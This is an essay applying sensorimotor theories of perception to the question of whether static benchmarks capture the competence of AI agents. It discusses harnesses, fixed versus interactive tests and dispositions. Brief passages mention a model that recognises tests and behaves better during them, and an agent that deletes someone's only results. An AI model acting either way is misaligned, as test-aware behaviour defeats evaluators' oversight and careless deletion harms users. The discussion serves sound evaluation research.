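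Several other groups found about as much adaptation when somebody else moved the person, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. A plausible explanation is that people notice a conflict between where they see their hand and where they feel it, and this conflict is the same whoever moves the hand. Researchers at the time largely came to agree that moving yourself helps but isn't essential. Irving Rock, who worked on the same problem, thought that movement mattered only because it let people register certain information.

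The best-known goggles experiments are Ivo Kohler's, in which people wore inverting lenses or prisms for long periods. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, solid objects at first looked rubbery and seemed to change size and shape. Wearers who kept active began to move correctly and later to see more correctly, but the improvement was partial and appeared only in the situations they had practised.

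Prinz doubts that the wearers' vision changed much. He cites brain studies that found the crucial changes in prism adaptation in areas associated with the body, not in the visual cortex. Whether he is right matters a lot for a theory of experience but less for competence, because everyone agrees that the wearers got better at getting around. It matters more for competence that their improvement was uneven, since anyone who watched a wearer only in a familiar setting would have overestimated her ability.

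### Seeing through the skin

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turns a camera image into a pattern of vibrations on a person's back. Later versions used the tongue. Di Paolo and colleagues report that people who controlled the camera began to sense their surroundings within a few days of training, while those who only received the device's signals did not learn to perceive anything new.

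This is striking, but users who control the camera both know how it has moved and can point it at whatever they are unsure about. To separate these two advantages, an experimenter would have to replay one user's footage on another user's back. As with the goggles, Prinz denies that the experience becomes visual, though he accepts that users can identify shapes and avoid obstacles. He thinks they learn to infer automatically where things are from what they feel, much as someone feels the texture of the ground through a cane.

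These experiments tested whether people had to act while they were learning. Lenay's light sensor is about using a skill rather than learning it, since even an expert can judge the distance to the lamp only if her arm moves.

It is less clear that she has to move the arm herself. The angles that determine the distance would be the same if somebody else lifted her arm, and a computer could calculate the distance from a recording of them. A yoked experiment could test whether a person can also work out the distance when someone else moves her arm.

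Some evidence suggests that causing the input yourself does matter at the moment of perceiving. Mark Wexler showed people ambiguous patterns of visual motion. They perceived the same pattern differently depending on whether they moved their own heads, moved a wheelchair with their hands, or were moved by an experimenter. This makes sense because if the view shifts just after you turn your head, the turn probably explains the shift, but if you did nothing, the object may have moved.

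In *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore (2001) proposed a much harsher test. One person would explore a scene normally. Another would receive the same changing image, but her eye movements would have no effect on it. Blackmore thought the second person would be blind if the theory was right.

O'Regan and Noë replied that the work with kittens had already tested this to some extent, and that adults might adapt to new contingencies faster than traditional theories suggest. They had found no volunteers, and they couldn't say how much faster adults would adapt, so the prediction is rather vague. An adult would start the experiment with a lifetime of mastery, so if she could still see after an hour, a defender of the theory could say that her mastery hadn't worn off yet.

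### Learning from recordings

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies these ideas to machines. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. He and Banafsheh Rafiee criticise the idea that a system can come to understand how physical things behave just by watching video. They argue that such a system is competent only while the world keeps behaving as it did in the system's data.

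Rafiee and Sutton take an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched a lot of traffic lights can predict that yellow follows green and red follows yellow. But they write that the system "has nothing to fall back on" if the light breaks, or if someone has to stop the traffic, set off the crossing signal or find the fault. A system of the kind they favour could step in, try things and correct itself. They think the two systems differ in kind, and that better predictions wouldn't remove the difference.

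Part of this is certainly true. Two pedestrian crossings can have lights that run through the same cycle, even though the button works at one and is a dummy at the other. If nobody presses either button during filming, the two recordings will be the same, and watching them will not reveal which button works, but pressing the buttons a few times would.

Even recordings in which people do press the button can mislead. People might mostly press it after waiting for a while, when the light is about to change anyway. The button would then seem to work at both crossings. A system that acts for itself has an advantage here, because it can press the button at other times and see whether the light responds.

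But the difficulty comes from what the recordings leave out, and other recordings might include it. A language model may have learned from repair manuals, engineers' accounts of finding faults, and complaints about dummy buttons, all written by people who did the acting themselves.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested how much agents can learn without acting. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented on a set of variables to find out which ones affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents did no experimenting during training. When the researchers let them act, they experimented and used what they found, even when the causal links had never appeared in the recordings. Language models trained only to predict text could also pick up such strategies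 from a few examples, when the examples included explanations.

These agents learned a strategy by watching and needed interaction only to use it. Similarly, a system could watch recordings of other buttons, learn from them to press at irregular times, and then try this on a button it had never seen.

The result counts against the broader claim that learning from recordings leaves a system helpless when patterns break. It doesn't refute the traffic-light example, because Lampinen's recordings were full of deliberate experiments and the recordings of the lights contain none. Rafiee and Sutton offer no experiments to support their view, and they say their ideas still need to become more precise and testable.

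Their criticism also only partly fits many current AI agents. Developers often train a language model on recorded text and then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing code, where the model acts and receives the results. It would be hard to say whether such a model learned its skill by watching or by acting.

### Choosing a test

A tester doesn't have to decide whether a skill must be learned by acting, because a simple test can detect a skill that seems to have come from acting. When Hein and colleagues tested whether a kitten would stretch out its paws, the surface came towards the kitten, which didn't have to walk anywhere or choose what to look at. The test still detected a difference between the effects of walking and riding. Held and Hein likewise detected adaptation to prisms by asking people to mark the corners of a square.

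In AI, too, how a skill was learned doesn't decide how it should be tested. Some chess programs learned entirely by playing against themselves, but a list of positions with known best moves is a reasonable way to measure much of their skill. Lampinen's agents learned without acting, yet the obvious way to test them is to let them act, because what an agent sees after its first experiment depends on which variable it chose to change.

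Having to move to use a skill doesn't settle how to test it either. Suppose a tester tells a user of the light sensor how far away the lamp is, and asks how much she must bend her elbow to keep the beep going as she raises her arm. A geometry student who had never worn the device could work this out, while an expert user might have no idea. The test is bad because it requires a calculation when the skill is practical. A question with fixed inputs needn't require one, as the kittens' paws show.

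Knowing how a system learned still helps, because it suggests where the system might fail. Kohler's wearers did badly in situations they hadn't practised, so a tester should have tried them somewhere new. If a system has only watched working traffic lights, the tester should include a broken one. The tester could show the system a film of the broken light and ask what it would do, or have it act at a simulated crossing.

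## How can the difference between a fixed test and an interaction be stated exactly?

A film of a broken traffic light and a simulated crossing test an agent differently. To state the difference exactly, it helps to list everything that affects what the agent senses and then check which parts each test leaves out.

O'Regan and Noë didn't state this difference exactly, and relied mostly on examples. In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) argue that the examples cover four different things, and define each one mathematically.

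### Five coupled equations

Buhrmann and colleagues would use five quantities, each of which can be a list of numbers, to describe a person squeezing a sponge between her thumb and forefinger. The state of the environment, *e*, includes how far the sponge is compressed. The sensor state, *s*, includes the pressure on her skin and the effort she feels. The internal state, *a*, is the activity of her nervous system. The motor command, *m*, is the set of signals sent to her muscles, and the body configuration, *p*, is the position of her fingers.

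Angulo and Acevedo-Valle, in *On Dynamical Systems for Sensorimotor Contingencies*, write out how these quantities affect one another. In the original letters, the equations are

ė = E(e, p)

ṡ = S(e, a)

ȧ = A(a, s)

ṁ = M(a)

ṗ = B(m, e)

A dot means a rate of change, and each capital letter stands for a rule that gives this rate from the quantities in brackets. The sponge changes according to its own state and the position of the fingers. What the person feels depends on the sponge and partly on her own nervous system. What she feels alters her nervous activity, which also changes by itself, and this activity drives her motor commands. The commands move her fingers against the resistance of the sponge, and the fingers compress it further, which changes what she feels. This circular influence makes the system a closed loop.

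The equations hold only for a limited time, because learning changes how a person responds. The boundary between the agent and the environment is also partly a choice, and Buhrmann and colleagues ask only that researchers keep to the one they choose.

An experimenter can open the loop in two places. To learn how the sponge and the hand behave, she could move the person's fingers herself, regardless of the person's intentions. This means dropping the equation ṁ = M(a) and choosing *m* freely. To learn how the person behaves, she could choose *s* freely instead, by applying a chosen pressure to the skin regardless of what the fingers were doing, and record the response.

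A static benchmark is like applying a chosen pressure. This is easy to miss because when Buhrmann and colleagues contrast open-loop and closed-loop contingencies, their open loop is the case where the experimenter moves the fingers.

### Four kinds of contingency

| Kind | What it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | How sensation would change with any possible movement, whatever caused the movement | Surroundings and body |
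| Sensorimotor habitat | All the paths that the agent would actually follow, from a range of starting points | Surroundings, body and internal activity |
| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern within those paths that helps with a task | All of these, and the task |
| Sensorimotor strategy | A way of organising such patterns that the agent uses because it is faster, more accurate or otherwise better | All of these, the task, and a standard of what is better |

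The sensorimotor environment is a relation between *s* and *m*, which in simple cases takes the form *s* = *g*(*m*). For the sponge, it includes the facts that pressure and effort rise as the fingers close, and that the feeling of touch vanishes once the fingers are wider apart than the sponge. These facts would be the same for anyone with similar hands.

To describe the habitat, we have to know how this particular person responds to what she feels. She might squeeze until the resistance reaches a certain level, let go until the pressure is almost gone, and then squeeze again, producing a rhythm. If she wants to tell soft sponges from hard ones, the rhythm is also a coordination, because how far her fingers travel before turning back depends on how soft the sponge is. If she tended to stroke the surface lightly, that would be part of her habitat too, but it wouldn't help with this task. If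 her job were to sort thousands of sponges, she would also need a strategy, because she would have to decide whether to squeeze each one once to save time or three times to be sure.

These distinctions clarify the example of the broken missile, which O'Regan and Noë credited with "ineffectual mastery". The missile might still fly in a regular way, but if this doesn't help it follow planes, it has a habitat without the relevant coordination.

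Buhrmann and colleagues suggest measuring the sensorimotor environment by changing *m* slightly and holding everything else constant, including the position of the body. Angulo and Acevedo-Valle object that body position can't so easily be treated as a constant. A motor command affects the senses largely by moving the body, and the same command to the fingers has a different effect when they are already pressed together.

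### Why the paths don't follow from the possibilities

Suppose a soft sponge pushes back with 2 units of force for every millimetre it is squeezed, and a hard one with 5. One person always squeezes until she feels 10 units. Her fingers travel 5 millimetres on the soft sponge and 2 on the hard one, so she can tell them apart by distance. Another person always squeezes by 4 millimetres and feels 8 units from the soft sponge and 20 from the hard one, so he can tell them apart by force. The two people have the same sensorimotor environment but different habitats.

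Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to a room. The walls limit what a person can do there, but they don't determine whether she meditates, lies down or exercises.

Some regularities exist only when somebody acts in a certain way. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gives the example of catching a fly ball in baseball. A fielder can run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant speed and grow at a constant rate, and if she keeps this up, she will catch it. She would not see this steady rise if she stood still.

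Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, describe a measurement of this kind on a real four-legged robot called Puppy. They calculated how well each motor signal predicted what each sensor would register next. When the motors received random commands, the signals mainly predicted the angles of the hips that the motors drive, and to a lesser extent the knees and feet of the same legs. When the robot ran in a coordinated way, the connections were stronger and had a different pattern, which also varied with the gait. In a left turn, for example, the right leg was dominant, especially its knee. The robot's body was the same throughout, so the random commands alone would have given a poor picture of what its sensors register when it runs.

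All this is true but fairly modest. The relation between squeezing and force leaves out *A* and *M*, the rules that describe the person, so nobody can work out from it alone what the person will do. But someone who knew all five rules and the starting state could calculate the whole path, so it doesn't follow that interaction adds something that no set of separate measurements could capture.

The same reasoning applies when the loop is open at the other point. A complete list of someone's reactions to pressure wouldn't determine on its own how squeezing a sponge would go, though it might if combined with the facts about sponges.

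### An agent that tells wide shapes from narrow ones

Buhrmann and colleagues did almost exactly this for a very simple simulated agent. The agent moves along a line that loops back on itself, past two bell-shaped bumps, and its task is to stay near the peak of the narrow bump and away from the wide one. A sensor measures how close the surface in front of the agent is. Two artificial neurons control the agent. One receives the rate at which the sensor reading changes, and the other sets the agent's speed and direction. The researchers had a computer try many variations of this network and keep those whose agents finished closest to the narrow peak, rather than designing the solution themselves.

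No single reading can distinguish the narrow bump from the wide one. Their height varies from trial to trial, so the agent's distance from the surface doesn't identify the bump. Neither does the rate at which that distance changes, because it depends on the agent's speed as well as the slope. The narrow bump is 0.03 units wide and the wide one 0.08, so at equal heights the steepest part of the narrow bump is about 2.7 times as steep. An agent crossing the wide bump 2.7 times as fast would therefore measure the same peak rate of change.

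The best agent approaches both bumps in the same way. When it reaches the narrow one, it starts to swing back and forth, creeps towards the peak and stays there. When it reaches the wide one, it moves away.

To explain this, the researchers first held the network's input at one value, waited for the network to settle, and noted how fast the agent would then move. They repeated this for every input that the bumps could produce. The network always settled on a speed of about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other. Some inputs led to only one of these speeds, but for inputs in a middle range the result depended on the network's starting state.

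No input makes the agent settle at a speed of zero, so it can't come to rest at the peak. It can stay there only if its own movement keeps changing its input, so that it heads first for one speed and then for the other.

The second step was to put the bumps back in. Buhrmann and colleagues took each combination of position *p*₀ and speed *v*₀, looked up the speed *v*ₛ that the network would settle on, and moved the agent a little way towards it:

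p₁ = p₀ + v₀ · dt

v₁ = v₀ + (v₀'s distance from vₛ) / k

Here *dt* is a short time and *k* sets how quickly the speed adjusts. They then calculated the new reading at *p*₁ and compared it with the old one. The result was close to a simple rule in which the agent moves to make a positive reading more negative and a negative reading more positive.

Both bumps push the network towards the same two speeds, but the stretches of the line where it tends towards each speed differ in size between the bumps. On the narrow bump, the agent's approach carries it far enough to start cycling between the two speeds. On the wide bump, it doesn't get as far, so it settles into one of the speeds and leaves.

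So the researchers explained a closed loop largely with open-loop measurements. They also correctly predicted, from the sensorimotor environment alone, the effect of swapping left and right in the agent's motor signal. Because the bumps are symmetrical, the agent should still tell them apart but scan the narrow one from the other side, and it did.

Buhrmann and colleagues point out a limit of this method. It uses the speeds that the network would reach if its input stayed the same, but a moving agent's input keeps changing. On the narrow bump, the network is always approaching one of the two speeds but never reaches it. The responses to fixed inputs show which speed it is approaching at each moment, but not exactly how it moves between them.

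The researchers also had to look at every input, not just a sample. When they later tried bumps of many heights and widths, they found that the agent's response depended on both. The taller a bump was, the wider it could be and still attract the agent. Someone who had tested the agent only on the original bumps could easily have concluded that it recognises narrow shapes.

### The same activity in two tasks

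O'Regan and Noë compared a brain state to a posture that could belong to more than one dance. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, found something like this in a simulated agent with two tasks. In one, it has to catch circles and avoid lines as they fall towards it. In the other, it has to balance a pole by moving from side to side. The agent sees through seven rays that spread out in front of it, and each ray feeds a sensory neuron. The sensory neurons connect to two neurons in the middle, which drive two motor neurons.

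The tasks require different skills. Networks evolved only for balancing were no better than random ones at sorting circles from lines, and those evolved only for sorting were just slightly better than random ones at balancing. But the best network from 100 attempts to evolve one for both tasks scored 95.8% on sorting and 95.4% on balancing. It received no signal identifying the task, and its connections never changed.

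Candadai and Izquierdo recorded this agent's neurons while it caught circles and while it balanced the pole. For part of the time, the input to the middle neurons and the output of the middle and motor neurons were almost exactly the same in both tasks. Candadai and Izquierdo showed this visually rather than with a statistic, by shifting one recording in time and laying it over the other. Yet during the matching periods, the agent was following a circle along the ray at the edge of its view in one task and keeping a pole upright near the centre in the other.

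This partly supports O'Regan and Noë's comparison. If you saw only the middle and motor neurons during this phase, you couldn't tell which task the agent was doing. But the result comes from a single agent, the match lasts for only part of each task, and it isn't evidence about experience. More importantly, the whole nervous system was not in the same state. The circle and the pole crossed different rays, so the sensory neurons must have been doing different things, and their signals happened to add up to the same input further in. A longer recording would also have revealed the task, because the activity leading up to the shared phase was different.

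### From sponges to software

The same equations can describe a language model that repairs software, although some of the quantities fit better than others. The model's context is the text it reads before producing its next output, including the instructions and the results of its earlier actions. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing that text.

| Quantity | Squeezing a sponge | Repairing software |
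|---|---|---|
| Environment, *e* | The sponge | Files, programs or a website |
| Sensor state, *s* | Felt pressure | Error messages, file contents and screenshots |
| Internal state, *a* | Nervous activity | Context and activations |
| Motor command, *m* | Signals to the muscles | Tool calls |
| Body configuration, *p* | Position of the fingers | Perhaps the folder or page the agent is in |

The model reads and acts through the harness, which plays the role of the rules *S* and *B*. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the harness must also run the loop of reasoning, action and observation, and enforce limits. It operates during the task, unlike an evaluation harness, which operates afterwards.

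The four kinds of contingency carry over fairly well. The sensorimotor environment is what every possible command would return, no matter who typed it. A tester could measure some of it without any model by sending commands through the harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses "trace" for the record of messages, tool calls and results in one run. The habitat would then be all the traces the agent would produce from various starting points. Editing a line, running the checks and reading the error is a coordination if it helps fix the code. Running only the three relevant checks first, because the full set takes an hour, is a strategy.

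Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Policy Distillation*, write the loop for language-model agents as a series of turns. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with those above, each turn *t* looks like this:

xₜ = H(wₜ)

uₜ ~ π(xₜ)

wₜ₊₁ ~ T(wₜ, uₜ)

Here *w* is the complete state of the harness and everything it keeps track of, such as files, permissions and past messages. *H* turns this into the context *x* that the model reads. The model is π, which assigns a probability to every possible output, and the symbol ~ means that one of these outputs, *u*, comes up at random with that probability. *T* gives the probability of each state that could follow once the harness has carried out the action. The probability of an entire run is the product, over all its turns, of

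π(uₜ | xₜ) · T(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ, uₜ).

### What a static benchmark samples

In a static benchmark, the tester writes a list of contexts, draws an output from π for each one, and scores it. The output never reaches *T*, so it has no effect on the next context. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model call as a limiting case of an agent that may answer once and do nothing else. A static benchmark is a collection of such one-turn runs.

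In an interactive evaluation, the tester chooses the first state and the rules *H* and *T*, and every later context depends on what the model has done. This is true even of a fixed environment, which starts in the same state and behaves the same way on every run, because a different action would lead to a different state.

A fixed test and an interaction differ in which contexts the model has to deal with. Suppose two models behave identically until a command fails, after which one reads the error message and the other repeats the command. If no context on the tester's list contains a failed command, the models will get the same score. If the tester lets them work on a real repository, commands will fail and the difference between the models will show. It would also show if the tester copied a failed command from somebody else's run and added it to the list.

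Zhu and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen3-8B, both ways on tasks that require several tool calls. Given recorded histories in which all the earlier steps were right, the model chose the right next action 53.4% of the time. When it had to carry out whole tasks by itself, it completed 3.1% of them. The gap between these scores proves very little by itself, because mistakes add up over the steps of a task. If a task took five steps and the model got each one right 53.4% of the time, it would succeed in only about 4% of tasks.

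A comparison between training methods is more informative. One version of the model, trained on pairs of better and worse outputs, chose the right action on recorded histories 72.4% of the time and completed 7.2% of the tasks. Another learned from situations that its own actions had led to, with a teacher model's behaviour as the example. It chose the right action on recorded histories only 59.9% of the time but completed 15.6% of the tasks. The fixed test therefore ranked the two versions in the opposite order to task completion. Zhu and colleagues think that a model can fit recorded actions well and still struggle once its own actions lead somewhere unfamiliar. That would explain the reversal, though the methods also differ in other ways.

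The equations also show that a model's output does not determine its effect on the environment. Suppose a model reads the same context in two projects and, in both, issues a command to empty a folder called "cache". The command deletes temporary files in one project and the only copy of someone's results in the other. This is a clearer case than the agent with the pole, because the context, the activations and the command are all identical. A more careful agent would have listed the folder's contents first, and its contexts in the two projects would then have differed.

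### Where the comparison strains

A language-model agent has no body in the sense that O'Regan and Noë had in mind. A developer can replace its harness overnight, whereas people keep the same eyes for life and have years to get used to them. Changing the harness can greatly affect how well the agent performs. Pan and colleagues ran the same model with different harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model solved 36.0% of them with a harness made of ordinary code, and 57.3% with a general-purpose coding agent given a similar plan as written instructions. The code harness came from work with a different model, which may explain its low score. On a test of using desktop programs, the corresponding scores were 47.1% and 47.9%, so the harness doesn't always make a difference.

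It is therefore unclear whose competence such a score measures. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats the tools as part of the environment, but counts the software that manages prompts and memory as part of the agent. Another researcher could reasonably count that software as environment too, leaving only the model as the agent. Buhrmann and colleagues would accept either choice, but researchers who choose differently may seem to disagree about an agent when they have only drawn its boundary in different places.

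The closest thing to a body position might be the folder an agent is working in. The same command to delete all files does different things in different folders, which is much like Angulo and Acevedo-Valle's objection about the body. But nothing about a folder resembles the way an eye's shape affects everything a person sees. Giving the agent a robot to control doesn't change the form of the loop either. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), moving and grasping are tools like any others, and the model makes one tool call per turn because the results of physical actions are hard to predict.

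Text also comes in separate pieces, while the original equations describe smooth change. They can describe how the pressure changes if you squeeze very slightly harder, but a command can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and changing one character can turn a harmless command into a disastrous one. This is a problem for the calculus more than for the idea. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) describes brains, bodies and environments as systems that jump from one state to another, where each jump goes with one sensation and one action. Two such systems can be joined to make a larger one, so the loop can be described without smooth change.

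Describing interaction as a series of turns leaves out the fact that, in ordinary life, the world keeps changing while an agent decides what to do. A ball keeps falling while the fielder makes up her mind. A live website may also change while a model writes its next command, though a private copy of a repository won't. Pak notes a similar gap in a simplified version of the sensorimotor theory, which assumes that only the agent's own actions change what it senses.

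In another respect, taking turns makes a language model easier to study with fixed inputs than the agent on the line. That agent's input changed before its network could settle, so its responses to fixed inputs only approximated its responses during a run. A language model's context stays the same while it produces an output. What it carries from one turn to the next is normally in the context, which a tester can copy if they have all of it. So if the tester gives the same model, with the same settings, the exact context that would come up in a run, each output will have the same probability as in the run.

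A tester can't easily know which contexts will come up. If an agent takes 20 actions and each has three possible results, it could end up with any of about 3.5 billion histories. The tester has to guess which of them matter, or let the agent act and see which one results.

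## Does the theory imply that static benchmarks miss something?

Someone who uses O'Regan and Noë's theory as a guide to AI might argue like this:

1. An agent's competence is its mastery of how its input depends on its actions.
2. Mastery is a disposition to act well across many such dependences.
3. A static benchmark fixes the inputs independently of the agent's actions.
4. So a static benchmark misses part of the agent's competence.

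O'Regan and Noë never made this argument. Its first premise is too broad, its third is false of some ordinary tests, and its conclusion can mean several different things. It still has some appeal, because a tester's prewritten list of contexts leaves out whatever the agent would have brought about by acting.

### Which competences depend on what comes back?

The theory makes mastery of sensorimotor contingencies a condition for perceiving, but it doesn't follow that every competence consists of such mastery. O'Regan and Noë's own account of awareness suggests that some don't. In that account, the distracted driver becomes aware of the red car by using his mastery "for the purposes of thought and planning". O'Regan and Noë take thought and planning for granted and don't try to explain them as further sensorimotor contingencies.

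Suppose an agent has to cancel a booking on a website it has never seen. The cancel button might be under "My trips" or "Help", or it might appear only after the agent logs in. Each click determines which page comes next, and if the agent opens the wrong menu, it has to notice and go back. Competence at this task consists largely of responding well to the results of its own clicks.

Suppose a system has to prove, in a language that a computer can check, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Nothing the system tries will change the statement, and whether the proof is correct depends only on the text it submits. A tester therefore loses nothing by setting this task with a fixed input.

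While searching for a proof, a system that can run the checker may submit a draft, learn that line 12 fails, and repair it. Proving something with a checker is therefore a different competence from proving it unaided, because it includes mastery of how the checker responds. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists formal mathematics alongside web navigation and coding as areas where evaluation is moving towards feedback.

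Xuan and colleagues would keep fixed tests and add interaction where it is "constitutive of the capability being measured". They think fixed inputs suit tasks such as classification, translation and summarising, where the question contains most of what matters. The first premise needs the same restriction. The argument then applies to cancelling bookings and repairing software, but not to translating a paragraph.

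### Does a competence belong to the model or to the model in its harness?

The second premise treats mastery as a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "tendency" among the many words philosophers have used for dispositions. A common example is fragility. A fragile glass would break if you struck it, even if nobody ever strikes it.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that a thing's dispositions depend only on the thing itself and the laws of nature. In *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997), he writes that two glasses that are exactly alike internally must be equally fragile. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions also depend on a thing's surroundings, and called these extrinsic. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If someone replaces the lock, the key loses this power, although the key itself has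 not changed.

Seungbae Park rejects her view in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) and names Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar as philosophers who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Someone who agrees with them could say that the key still has the power to open locks of a certain shape, and that only the door has changed.

The same question arises for two identical copies of a model if one has a harness that returns whole error messages and the other has a harness that cuts them off after fifty lines. On Lewis's view, the copies have the same dispositions, but on McKitrick's view they may differ in their power to repair a particular repository. O'Regan and Noë's view is closer to McKitrick's, since moving the guidance system of the missile in their example to a funfair could change what the system has mastered without changing the system itself.

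Lewis also describes dispositions that come in pairs. If he and a certain disc came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the two form a system with a disposition. He thinks it doesn't usually matter which we say. For AI agents it can matter commercially, because one company may supply the model and another the harness.

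In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin identify a language model with only the mathematical function at its core, which takes a list of tokens (short pieces of text) and gives a score to every possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including any software that inserts instructions or runs the code the model writes.

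Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Background conditions are like the lighting when an expert tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he fails in bad light, he still has the ability.

They say a model "tries" to do a task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output. They suggest checking this by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would get the original sum right but fail this check, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

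On this account, identical models have the same general capabilities whatever their harnesses. But the account is very generous: some possible harness includes a calculator, so on a literal reading almost any model that can operate one is able to multiply 20-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin also recognise "deployment-specific" abilities. To assess these, an evaluator holds fixed the conditions that users can't change. Deployment-specific abilities are more useful to someone choosing a model for a job, and they are closer to mastery, which also depends on a job and a setting.

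Other researchers include the harness in the agent. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, so two copies of a model in different harnesses are different agents. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness software, likewise locates agency in the coupling between the model and the structure around it.

Researchers have measured how much difference a harness makes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the software tasks of SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons rely on a single run of each combination of model and harness, although scores from ten runs of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points.

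They therefore ran seven models in three popular harnesses and also repeated runs without changing anything. Switching the harness typically changed the outcome on 13% of 45 hard repair tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. No harness was best for every model.

Liu and Han did find some real effects in particular combinations of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a larger set of tasks. The drop coincided with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode didn't let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other two on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also cite a finding that models trained on records from one harness can lose up to 29 points when they move to another, which is a little like the trouble people have with new glasses.

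In most comparisons across many tasks, the model matters more than the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The three models in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) kept the same ranking in all three harness settings on long AI research tasks, although *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse rankings on some benchmarks. So it is reasonable to treat much of an agent's competence as the model's own, but the exceptions are large enough that a tester who wants to predict how an agent will perform at work should test it with the harness it will use there.

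### Dispositions that vanish when someone tests them

Philosophers used to assume that something is disposed to respond in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way under the right stimulus. If that were true, a tester could detect any disposition by applying the stimulus and watching.

Lewis credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting this idea. In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it unbreakable. The glass is fragile now, like every other glass from the same production line, yet it wouldn't break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if testing for it would make it vanish. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish, if testing for the disposition would produce it.

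Similarly, suppose a company redirects every dangerous customer request from a reckless AI model to a more cautious one. The reckless model is still disposed to comply, but no customer will ever see it do so. Harding and Sharadin discuss a content filter that blocks every harmful answer a model produces. They say the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the deployment-specific ability.

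A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them is not finkish if nothing inside it changes when the test begins. It responds one way to contexts that look like tests and another way to contexts that look like work, and the tester sees only the first response when they need the second. This can invalidate an interactive benchmark as well as a static one, since an unrealistic simulated company may also look like a test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) counts test recognition among the problems that most benchmarks face.

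Lewis also points out that some dispositions need time because they work through a gradual build-up of something, such as electric charge, tiny cracks or irritation. This is more of a problem for short tests, since a single question may be over before the build-up has begun. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that language models make mistakes more often when their earlier responses contain errors, so a model might do well on every separate question and badly on the thirtieth step of a job. But a tester could also check for this with a fixed input, by writing a context that already contains ten mistakes and seeing what the model does next.

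### When a model's own text becomes its input

The third premise is harder to defend for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, read that line back along with the question, add 68, and answer 408. The tester wrote only the question. If the model writes 350 instead of 340, it will answer 418 unless it catches the mistake later.

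Whether the inputs in this test are fixed depends on what counts as the system. The function that Harding and Sharadin call the model takes in its own earlier output at every step, perhaps thousands of times during one question, so the third premise is false for that function. If the system also includes the software that feeds the text back, one question goes in and one answer comes out, so the premise is true.

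Xuan and colleagues don't count a model's private working as interaction. They require a loop that passes through something external, such as a tool, a user or another agent, and what comes next must depend at least partly on what the system did before. Their definition also excludes a conversation in which the tester has scripted every later message. They have good reason to exclude private working, because the model reads back only what it wrote. If it miscalculates and writes 350, it reads back 350, whereas a calculator would have returned the correct answer, 340.

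Still, the way a model uses its own text can make a large difference. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe work by Yao and colleagues on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. A simple program that organised the model's reasoning raised its success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%. The four numbers in each puzzle were fixed, so a static benchmark can detect an ability that depends on a loop, as long as the loop doesn't need anything from outside.

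Some tests with fixed questions are still interactive. If a model can search the web while answering "Who chairs the committee?", the pages it reads depend on what it searches for, even if the question is a year old. The third premise holds only for tests in which nothing outside the system responds to its actions.

### Three meanings of "misses"

If a model repeats a failing command instead of reading the error message, a static benchmark might be unable to reveal this tendency in principle, because no fixed input could bring it out. The benchmark might also miss the tendency in practice, because a suitable input exists but the benchmark doesn't include it. Or it might give a misleading score, so that someone who relies on it picks the wrong model.

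For this tendency, the claim about what is possible in principle is false, because a tester can add a copied failure to the list.

A benchmark can leave a tendency untested without its score being misleading. If the models that do best on programming questions also recover best from errors, a benchmark that never tests error recovery could still rank them correctly. We can only find out whether they do by measuring it, not from a theory of perception.

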